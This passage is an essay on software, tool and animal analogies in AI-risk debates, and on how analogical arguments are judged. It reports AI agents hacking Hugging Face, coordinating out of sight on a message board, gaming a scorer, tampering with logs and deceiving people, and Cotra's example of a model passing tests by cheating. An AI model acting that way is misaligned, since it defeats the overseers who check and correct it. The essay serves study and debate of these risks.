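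This sensitivity is good evidence that nobody can predict the details of a trained network. But the loss, which is also a property of the whole network, is fairly predictable, and researchers have derived some abilities from the behaviour of neurons, at least in small networks. Havlík's argument is therefore stronger as a description of what people can work out in practice today than as a claim that these abilities can't be reduced to their parts.

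### Calculators and mathematicians

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish capability from intelligence, using the calculator as their example of capability. Calculators contain many efficient methods for doing arithmetic and have outperformed people at it for over a century. Few would call one intelligent. It can't notice that two of its methods are similar or adapt one of them to a new kind of problem.

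Krakauer and colleagues describe intelligence as doing more with less. A gifted mathematician, they write, is not "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Mathematicians often calculate badly, but they find analogies that let a few ideas cover many cases, such as the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that developers who train models to do well on one benchmark after another are instead producing a huge stock of separate capabilities. They regard intelligence in language models as unproven.

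Research on how models do arithmetic gives this view some support. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on sums of up to nine digits and found that it hadn't learned general rules for addition. In this respect the model is worse than a calculator, which uses the same method for every sum it can display. The bags of heuristics in other models are also consistent with the idea that a model is many narrow devices.

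Other results from 2025 and 2026 fit it less well. Claude 3.5 Haiku reused a fact about last digits to date journal volumes, and Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about months by treating them as numbers. Nobody built that connection into Llama, but the analogy is simple and a long way from the inverse square law.

Krakauer and colleagues also point out that people can learn from a single sentence what a monkey learns only through long trial and error, and they say that no one has yet shown a comparable effect in a language model. In-context learning looks like at least a partial counterexample, since Gemma-2 picked up the rule that each sum is one too high from a few lines of text. Unlike a person, though, it would lose the rule when the conversation ended.

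Even if the comparison with calculators is right, it offers little support for the fourth premise. Krakauer and colleagues expect models to surpass people in many capabilities, and they say that no theory predicts which tasks models will manage simply by getting larger. They also define intelligence as requiring economy, so a system could achieve a great deal by brute force and still not meet their definition. Most importantly, a calculator's makers choose its functions, but nobody decides which abilities training will add to a larger model.

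### Size, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and tools

The early evidence came from families of models that differed mainly in size. Wei and colleagues reported that the developers of GPT-3 and several other families used the same amount of training text for every size, so differences in ability within a family are probably due mostly to size. They also warned that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, because better data or training methods can lower it.

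GPT-3 became able to add as it grew, but a later model could add at less than a twentieth of the largest GPT-3's size. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that LLaMA 3 8B got 100% of simple additions and subtractions right before any training in following instructions. It has 8 billion weights, fewer than the version of GPT-3 that got only 8% of three-digit sums right.

Recent gains are harder to interpret because newer systems combine greater scale with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results), longer reasoning before an answer, and tools. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, has a separate section on reasoning models, which handle multi-step tasks through extensive reinforcement learning and by searching for a solution while they answer. If such a system solves problems that its predecessor couldn't, the improvement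 alone does not show how much size contributed.

Factors other than size can have large effects. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems by 61 percentage points without changing its weights. That is almost as much as the 72 points GPT-3 gained on three-digit sums from a thirteenfold increase in size. To measure the effect of size alone, researchers would have to hold the data, the rewards, the length of the reasoning and the tools constant, which is expensive for the largest models.

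Reinforcement learning also makes some new abilities less surprising. Developers who reward correct solutions to mathematics problems intend the model to get better at mathematics, so the improvement is close to something they built it to do. But rewards also gave OpenAI's models a habit of mentioning goblins, which nobody at the company had intended.

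## Software comparisons used to dismiss AI risk

Ordinary software can kill people. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of programming errors. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost the company more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody thinks either program wanted anything or had gained new abilities. So a language model could be dangerous even if it were a program in exactly the same sense as bubble sort, and anyone who argues that it is not dangerous because it is a program needs a further premise.

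Arguments that dismiss AI risk by comparing AI to software need different premises for different dangers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish between AI that might lead to human extinction through accidents and misuse and AI that might do so by adopting goals contrary to human interests. They set out three popular arguments against such risks as premises and conclusions, including the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Four arguments based on software can be laid out in the same way. All four are mainly about systems with goals of their own, so they do little to rule out misuse. For example, Swoboda and colleagues cite a program for designing medicines that had no goals and took no action, but that researchers could easily repurpose to propose thousands of potential chemical weapons.

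### An adviser like Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most careful of these comparisons. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that expected advanced AI to be an agent, meaning a system that acts on its own to bring about a goal. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, proposed Google Maps as a better model. It scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. His argument runs roughly as follows:

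1. Software like Google Maps calculates which option is best and displays it, but doesn't carry it out.
2. In nearly all software, calculating and carrying out are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the second.
3. Advanced AI will probably have the same separate steps.
4. A program that only displays its results has no reason to deceive anyone.

Conclusion: people can build a very capable AI as a tool, which would be far safer than an agent.

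If three routes take 30, 35 and 42 minutes, a tool and an agent both choose the first. The tool shows the user all three times, while the agent starts the car. Karnofsky also answered the objection that a program might need to act in order to gather data. He said a tool would treat its data as fixed and could recommend that people collect more. He was arguing that a safer design was available and that the institute had neglected it, not that AI is harmless.

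A language model fits part of this description well. The model writes text, and separate software either shows the text to a person or passes it to another program as a command. Whoever runs the model can choose not to pass its text to other programs.

The premise about deception is harder to defend. Programmers write the code that displays a route in Google Maps, so they know the display matches the calculation. In a language model, training produces both the advice and its explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, but it had computed the answer differently. This was probably not deceit, but the explanation was wrong even though nobody had programmed the model to give a wrong one.

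Advice can also do harm when many people follow it. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that drivers act on Google Maps' recommendations, which changes the traffic. One possible result is Braess's paradox, in which everyone takes the route that is fastest for them and everyone arrives later.

Suppose 4,000 drivers have a choice of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A navigation app then adds a side street that connects the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. The app sends everyone down both narrow roads, and each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that would now take 85 minutes.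 Every trip is 15 minutes longer, even though the app only gives advice and its advice to each driver is correct.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern mainly objects that people won't be content with tools, even if tools are safer. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, faster software can at most double the speed of the whole process, while a competitor without an overseer doesn't have this limit.

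The overseer also contributes less as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where each team combines people and computers, people at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to examine, how long to calculate and which experiments to run can learn more than one that has to take its data as given. An agent can also always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The comparison covers only performance, not any damage an agent might do while learning.

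*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that even a tool AI that gives honest advice could recommend being turned into an agent. When someone asks it for the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that economic pressure will push AI development as far as dangerous agents. She distinguishes systems that seize every opportunity to maximise some outcome from systems that merely tend to bring it about. If maximisers have bad side effects, customers have a reason to prefer the second kind, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

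Grace also described what the world might look like if various parts of the case for AI risk were wrong. In one scenario, most demand is for systems that transform inputs without trying to achieve anything, and training never unexpectedly produces an agent. In another, AI systems pursue all sorts of goals but rarely do anything shocking.

Her first picture is out of date. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' campaign against building superhuman AI, points out that developers now make agents on purpose because their customers want them. It also claims that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training for effectiveness makes systems more driven as well. The commercial trend isn't evidence for this second claim, which depends on how trained systems behave.

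Another approach, a compromise, keeps Karnofsky's two steps but automates both. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described it in March 2023 in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra accidentally teaching AI to deceive us*. One model proposes plans, and people reward it for those they understand and approve of. Another model carries the plans out. People might read only one plan in 10,000, which Cotra thinks would be enough to train the first model. But developers would give up good strategies that a model can't explain. Go programs, for instance, play strong moves that baffle experts.

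### Cotra's objection to the comparison

In the same interview, Rob Wiblin gave a sympathetic version of the view that AI is like Google Maps: people designed these tools to do what they want, and such tools have never spun out of control before. Cotra answered that someone thought about what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas AI systems come from a "black box search procedure" that encourages them to be creative, to act as agents and to understand their situation. She finds breeding or raising an animal a closer comparison, though she calls all such analogies leaky and would rather have good experiments.

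A model isn't dangerous just because nobody wrote its behaviour. Nobody wrote the chess judgement of recent versions of Stockfish either, and Stockfish is still a chess program. Cotra's point about what training encourages matters more, because developers reward language models for succeeding at open-ended tasks, and a model can often appear successful in several ways.

Cotra gives the example of a model that writes code, which its developers check with a few automatic tests. Suppose the code is meant to sort any list, and the only test is the list 3, 1, 2. Code that always prints 1, 2, 3 would pass the test, and the model would get its reward. If the developers notice and penalise this, the model will probably stop. But it may have learned either not to cheat at all or just not to cheat where people look. Cotra says researchers have different intuitions about which is more likely, and she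 wanted experiments to find out.

Cotra's argument also doesn't depend on AI systems having a single goal, which Karnofsky found missing from Google Maps. In Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025), *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, she says that AI systems may well have messy and inconsistent drives, as people do, and still come to resist human control. Her argument doesn't show how likely this is.

### Machines without values

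The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, published an essay in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, who had compared AI to a meteorite heading for Earth. It argues that he misunderstands who is in control:

1. Only living things have values or preferences of their own.
2. Machines aren't alive, so people have to tell them what to value and how much.
3. Something without values of its own can't act against its program.

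Conclusion: AI can't become truly autonomous, and people remain responsible for what it does.

The essay's strongest point is about responsibility. It discusses military drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020 and could select targets without a connection to an operator. People still built the drones and decided what should count as a target, and calling such a weapon "out of control" can excuse them from responsibility.

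But the essay doesn't show that machines are safe, and that isn't quite its aim. It calls autonomous weapons a serious problem and accepts that one can get out of control and kill people unintentionally, as a train or a car can, which means a system can do damage without having values.

The claim about acting against a program is ambiguous in the same way as "built to do". When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, they weren't acting against their training, but nobody at OpenAI wanted this habit. Whether it counts as a preference makes no practical difference.

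The essay also points out that computers have an off switch. This is a real advantage if someone realises in time that it is needed. Knight Capital could also have turned its computers off. Gwern remarks that no high-speed trading firm can stay profitable while involving many people in its decisions, which makes it hard for anyone to find a fault before the losses mount.

### Systems that only talk

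Noah Smith's 2023 essay on Noahpinion compares a chatbot to the old trick with a fake hand in a sleeve. People see a hand and assume that there is an arm. His argument is about what might be missing:

1. A person who talks intelligently usually has the other human abilities too, but a language model may not.
2. A language model only produces text, and only when someone asks it to.
3. Other skills and powers require engineers to build different systems.

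Conclusion: there is no plausible way for a language model to destroy humanity.

The warning about the missing arm was sound, and Cotra gave a similar one in her interview that year. Models that did well in school exams still failed at long series of mundane steps, such as filling in web forms. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only 12% of the time. Cotra attributes 99.99% accuracy to people on such steps, which would raise the success rate for the whole task to 99.8%.

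The evidence so far is largely against the claim that other skills need different systems. Smith wrote that language models couldn't do physics and expected engineers to have to combine separate systems. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 worked problems to make a Qwen model much better at a demanding mathematics competition. Long tasks are now possible too, since OpenAI's agents kept working on a technical project for several days in July 2026.

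Smith thought a language model left running all the time might just produce "reams and reams of text". But computer commands are also text, and the developers who connected models to other systems didn't need to build a separate model for each skill.

One of Smith's readers objected that people who worried about AI saw the chatbots of 2023 as a step toward more powerful systems, and that hardly any of them expected those chatbots to destroy the world. Smith's conclusion may therefore be true of the models he was writing about, but it gives little reason for confidence about later ones.

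### Plans and truth

Saba narrows the question by definition. Hurricanes and knives can cause harm, he says, but the danger that people fear from AI requires an intelligent being with beliefs, desires and intentions. His argument then has four premises:

1. To pursue a harmful goal, a system has to divide its plan into subgoals.
2. Before it moves on, it has to know that it has achieved the current subgoal.
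3. To know this, it must be able to tell what is true.
4. A language model can't tell what is true, and a larger one can't either.

Conclusion: a language model can't carry out a harmful plan.

A program can check whether it has finished without knowing anything in Saba's sense, as bubble sort does. His argument is stronger as a claim about reliability. Language models do state falsehoods confidently, and an agent that wrongly treats one step as complete will base the next step on a mistake.

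However, many computer tasks have results that a system can check, such as whether a program runs or a file exists. To carry out a plan, a system only has to respond correctly to these results, not judge truth in general. Saba also admits that people can be harmed by believing what a model tells them, but his definition doesn't count this as a danger from the model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

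In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

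About 1,200 agents used the board, although each ran in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the report, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the test problems were impossible, and that the attack on Hugging Face was part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring.

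The incident is strong evidence against the claims that language models only talk and can't carry out a plan. OpenAI had built these systems as agents, as Gwern predicted developers would, so the incident doesn't directly test Karnofsky's proposal. It doesn't refute the Internet Governance Project's claim that machines have no values either. The dispute about that claim is now largely over how to describe what happened.

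### Misdirected agents or a software failure

On one reading, the agents were pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks the incident matches earlier predictions about AI so closely that readers would have dismissed it as fiction. One of those predictions, which Swoboda and colleagues explain, is that some intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Unauthorised access to a computer is such a resource. Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

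On the other reading, OpenAI gave an unreliable program too much access. It set unsolvable problems, relied on a scorer that could be exploited and failed to keep the sandboxes closed. Companies have had similar trouble with automated scripts that had permission to change files they should not have touched. Before the incident, the Internet Governance Project had advised people to "always look for the human(s) behind the machine", and this incident involved many human decisions.

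The way the agents failed is evidence against calling this simple unreliability. A faulty program typically does something useless or harmful regardless of the result, as Knight Capital's did when it made money-losing trades. The agents worked toward one goal over several days and tried more than one way to achieve it.

But that purpose was to score well on a test OpenAI had given them. The month before, METR had reported a similar pattern more widely in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or seem to complete it. METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The evidence so far suggests agents that use forbidden means to reach an assigned goal. They are closer to Grace's systems that merely tend towards a goal than to the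 single-minded maximisers she contrasts them with, though she expected systems that merely tend towards a goal to do little that was shocking.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. A badly configured test could explain one incident, but the same kind of behaviour at several companies suggests a common cause. That cause might be the way developers train agents or a shared habit of giving agents too much access, and the number of incidents alone doesn't show which.

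Differences between agents could help to separate the two explanations. A reader's comment on the LessWrong repost of the report quotes an agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and refused to take part. If access alone explained the attack, agents in similar positions should have behaved similarly. One refusal could be due to chance, since models sample their tokens at random, so better evidence would be what proportion of agents refuse and in what circumstances.

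The agents' written reasoning is the most striking evidence and needs the most care. Mother Jones reports that one agent wrote "We should obey collective", delayed, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. Claude's false account of how it did addition is a reason for caution, but Claude gave that account afterwards, whereas an agent's chain of thought comes before its actions and feeds into them. METR's June report found that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. The text is therefore fairly good evidence of how the agents arrived at their actions, but weaker evidence that they felt anything like loyalty.

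Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent only six days in total investigating at OpenAI. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, and found it unreliable at this kind of work. This gives some support to Saba's point about truth, because it shows that a model can contribute to an attack and still be a poor judge of what happened. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

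Smith argued in 2023 that a rogue language model would do something less than catastrophic first, and that organisations would then be on their guard. OpenAI did respond, by slowing some of its research and strengthening its security and monitoring. Cotra is less confident than Smith about how much time such warnings leave. She expects very rapid progress over the following six months and isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

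METR wants companies to log incidents like this one and have the most serious ones investigated, to find out what "motives" were behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. Developers could help answer this by giving the same model problems it can solve, or by training another version with better checks on how it reached its answers. If the cheating disappears when the problems are solvable, the design of the test was probably a large part of the cause. If it stops only when the training changes, tighter security will still limit the damage, but an agent with legitimate access to important systems will have the same tendency to cheat.

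## What makes an analogy about AI risk legitimate

People who warn about AI risk use comparisons as freely as people who dismiss it. Cotra rejected the comparison with Google Maps, but in the same interview she compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its keeper's face as an adult. That comparison needs a supporting argument as much as a comparison with software does. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied when arguments from analogy work, mostly using examples unrelated to computers.

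### From a known case to an unknown one

An argument by analogy starts from a source, the familiar thing, and draws a conclusion about a target, the less familiar thing. It lists features that the two share, picks out a further feature of the source and infers that the target has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that other planets might have life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument in two columns, a layout it takes from the philosopher Mary Hesse:

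| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Orbits the sun | Orbits the sun |
| Shared | Has a moon | Has moons |
| Shared | Turns on an axis | Turns on an axis |
| Inferred | Supports life | May support life |

Hesse's 1966 account divides the source's features into three groups. The positive analogy consists of features the target is known to share, the negative analogy of features it is known to lack, and the neutral analogy of features that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. (The encyclopedia traces the terms to John Maynard Keynes.) The inferred feature always comes from the neutral analogy, because we already know whether the target has the others.

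Bubble sort and a language model both run on an ordinary computer and consist of simple steps, and these shared features are part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the origin of their behaviour, since a programmer wrote bubble sort's swaps and training set the model's weights. The disputed feature, doing only what the makers foresaw, began in the neutral analogy because it was not yet known whether the two shared it.

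An inference from analogy is never certain, so its legitimacy depends largely on how strong its conclusion is. Reid wrote only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that other planets had inhabitants.

### Which similarities count

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to an analogy's conclusion, unless it is known to be irrelevant. This suggests judging an analogy by counting resemblances. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he inferred that it would probably attract lightning too. He ended with "Let the experiment be made", and his inference turned out to be right.

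But counting similarities can also support nonsense. Having the same colour, for swans, follows the same logical rules as having the same length, for line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of equal length do too, because the shared rules have no bearing on why swans gather.

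Psychologists offer a better guide. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that analogies depend on shared relations between the parts of each thing, and that the parts themselves can look quite different. People often use water to understand electricity. Water in a pipe looks nothing like current in a wire, but the same kind of formula describes both:

pressure difference = flow of water × a constant

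voltage difference = current × resistance

Doubling the pressure difference doubles the flow of water, just as doubling the voltage doubles the current. Dedre Gentner found that in analogies, people prefer to match systems of relations connected by causes or mathematics over isolated facts.

People are worse at finding such matches in memory. In a 2015 study that Gentner describes, participants had to make a persuasive case about a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% used the film as an analogy when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. This may help explain why people compare language models to other software, which also runs on computers, or to humans, who also write fluent sentences. Neither resemblance shows that the underlying relations match.

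Even a good match of relations can mislead. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But the case for life is stronger for the warmer Mars, because life is harder in freezing conditions. In this case, a difference between the source (Antarctica) and the target (Mars) strengthens the conclusion.

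The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two requirements for an analogy. In the source, there must be a clear connection, such as a cause or a proof, between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference between the source and the target matters only if it breaks that connection.

In a 1932 British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a dead snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, partly because the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court applied the principle to a firm whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defect. The crane resembled the lift far more than the lift resembled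 a bottle of ginger beer, but the courts gave more weight to the chance to inspect than to the resemblance.

Some philosophers doubt that any general test can tell whether an analogy is legitimate. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes John Norton's view that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the world and that no general scheme can replace it. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that they were mountain tops. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way on the moon as on Earth. The difficulty with Norton's view is that people are often trying to establish the common fact itself. This is usually true of disputes about AI, because the participants don't yet agree on which facts govern both a trained model and an animal, or both a trained model and an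 ordinary program.

### Four jobs

How close an analogy has to be depends on what someone uses it for.

An analogy can illustrate an idea without being accurate in every detail. Rob Wiblin compared predicting advanced AI to working out how an octopus will think when octopuses don't exist yet and people can study only their ancestors, sea snails. The comparison illustrates that future systems may differ greatly from present ones. Biologists could object that octopuses aren't descended from sea snails, but that wouldn't affect this point, and neither do the physical differences between AI and octopuses.

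An analogy can also show that something is possible. Before anyone had built an aeroplane, birds proved that something heavier than air could fly. Differences such as feathers don't make the example irrelevant, but it does have to belong to the kind of thing under discussion. Birds also didn't show when people would succeed or whether they would do it with flapping wings.

Using an example to refute a general claim is closely related. Pocket calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so not every machine that outperforms people at something will take over. This doesn't show that superhuman AI would be safe, as people sometimes conclude, because it leaves open what any other machine will do. Similarly, a small interpreter refutes the claim that a fixed program can run only what its author wrote.

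The most demanding use of an analogy is to make a conclusion probable. Engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted beam by measuring water in a suitable system of pipes, because the same equations govern both. This works only if the two systems agree in everything that affects the answer, so a leak in the pipes would spoil the prediction. Wiblin's illustration doesn't have to meet this standard, so a mistake about sea snails does it no harm.

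The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the conclusion that an idea is worth investigating from the stronger conclusion that it is probable and the weaker one that it is possible. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on animals and then on people confirmed the guess, but the curved tails alone had only been a reason to run those tests. Many analogies about AI would be unobjectionable if people used them only to decide what to investigate.

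### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long online dispute by criticising most of the analogies used to discuss AI risk. His examples included comparisons of AI to a superior alien species invited to be our slaves (Stuart Russell), nuclear weapons (Geoffrey Hinton) and an engineered virus (Joe Carlsmith). Barnett didn't mind people using such analogies to explain an idea, but he objected that audiences mistake them for arguments and come away with a detailed picture of future AI that no evidence supports.

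He also thought people chose analogies for the image they evoke. He suspected that Cotra picked a chimpanzee instead of a golden retriever because the retriever would have undermined her conclusion. He granted that the chimpanzee analogy shows that an AI system could turn out dangerous despite a careful upbringing, but he saw no strong reason to prefer it to the retriever as a guide to what will probably happen. He agreed that Google Maps is a bad analogy and asked whether the chimpanzee was much better.

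One reader answered that the retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny share of the world's species, and each took a long time. Barnett replied that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, but training selects AI systems for it, so training resembles breeding more than adopting a wild animal.

This exchange is more informative than either analogy alone. One likely reason retrievers are safer than chimpanzees is that they were selected over many generations for living with people, which raises the question of whether training does the same for AI. Cotra's case of a model that learns only to pass its developers' tests is a reason to doubt that it always does. Experiments can test this without relying on an animal analogy.

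Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Barnett, arguing that critics should ask whether an analogy supports the specific point someone is making, rather than rule out the thing compared. Future AI will resemble aliens, pets and today's language models in some ways and differ from them in others. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare compared a person to a summer's day. Someone had recently compared language models to mattresses, and Byrnes said he would think less of a critic who objected that nobody can sleep on a language model.

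Barnett accepted much of this but complained that the criticism was one-sided. On forums where people worried about AI, he had met far more resistance for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he expected to meet for comparing it to aliens, which nobody has ever observed. Byrnes answered that people should stop objecting to either comparison in itself.

Byrnes is right that an argument by analogy should be judged by whether its point follows from a relevant shared cause, however flattering or unflattering the chosen animal is. But Barnett was also worried about what audiences absorb besides the point, and Byrnes conceded that people who make a valid point by analogy usually also choose words that create a mood in its favour. Experiments are needed to measure how much this affects an audience.

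### Trends and aliens

Barnett wanted people to rely on detailed arguments and evidence instead. To explain where his own expectations differed, he described AI systems as "born directly into our society", shaped by people and socially integrated with them. He called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and said he meant it as an evocative picture, not an argument. One critic pointed out that the wording reassures readers by making them think of children. Another argued that extrapolating a trend is itself a less direct form of reasoning by analogy.

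Extending a trend is somewhat like drawing an analogy, with recent systems as the source and future ones as the target. It assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue to do so. But unlike analogies with animals, this method can be tested on the past. A forecaster can extend the data up to 2023 out to 2025 and compare the result with what happened. Such a test can't rule out a sudden change later, like the delayed jump in the small network that learned modular addition.

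Another participant defended comparing AI to aliens. An unknown species could be friendly, hostile or uninterested, so the comparison conveys that people don't know what to expect. Comparing future AI to today's language models may be more dangerous, because it seems so natural that people are tempted to assume present patterns will hold. Barnett answered that "alien" often evokes something much more specific, such as a film species that wants to exterminate people and shares no history or concepts with them. Language models learned from human text, so a speaker would have to argue that they share no concepts with people.

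By Bartha's standard, an analogy with aliens can't make any conclusion about AI probable, because nobody knows any facts about aliens from which a further feature could follow. Aliens can still serve in a thought experiment. Suppose reliable news arrived that they would reach Earth in 20 years, with no other information. Few people would say the lack of precedent made preparation unnecessary. This counts against the rule that people needn't worry about a danger without precedent. An imaginary case can test that rule because the rule is about what to do when information is missing, but the case doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

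### Experiments on comparisons and wording

*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public and found tools, brains, computers, libraries and children among the common ones. One respondent called AI "a very smart scientific calculator with access to the internet". Another described it as a child that needs to learn.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether such portrayals change what people believe. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos, or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and discussed which tasks they suit. The third presented them as possible companions with intentions. The videos shared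 an introduction, a conclusion, a narrator and an explanation of how models learn from data. All participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

People who had seen the companion video credited language models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos didn't change those ratings, though they did affect other attitudes, such as trust in what the models write. About nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and got similar results. They also had participants use a model's answers to look up facts. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Comparing a model to a machine can therefore help users check facts, whether or not it is a good argument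 about risk.

A larger experiment found hardly any effect from wording alone. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version described the systems in human terms, for example by stating that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other had the same content without the human terms, so that phrase became "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and the effect of AI on society.

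The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors. A factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of 13 measures favoured the view that the human terms made no meaningful difference, and the other was inconclusive.

A separate group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change), and their confidence in safety testing fell (Bayes factor of about 37). So one reading session could change opinions, but there was no clear evidence that the warnings made these readers more worried about losing control of AI, although they were asked about that too.

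The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Hou and colleagues changed the words and kept the content, while the companion video told viewers something different about what language models are. The experiments also measured different things, since a person can believe that a model has intentions without changing their mind about jobs or safety tests. Both were short, and Hou and colleagues note that human terms might have more effect after months or years of exposure. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) proposes that people also judge a decision-making system differently depending on which of these names they hear, and notes that researchers have used them without much consistency.

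Neither experiment tested an analogy involving chimpanzees, aliens or sorting programs. Barnett's claim that risk analogies leave people with false pictures is reasonable but largely untested, as is the corresponding worry about reassuring comparisons.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, who saw AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The groups differed on how important AI safety is, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so seeing AI as a tool doesn't always go with dismissing those risks. The survey can't show whether seeing AI as a tool or an agent caused the experts' opinions about risk, because someone who had concluded on other grounds that AI is easy to control would naturally describe it as a tool.

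### Evolution as a model of training

The comparison with human evolution has the most developed argument of any used to warn about AI. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. It produced people who care about food, sex, friendship and status. Most of them don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the comparison, expects something similar from AI. Training would select a system for good results, but the system might end up with other aims that only happened to produce those results during training.

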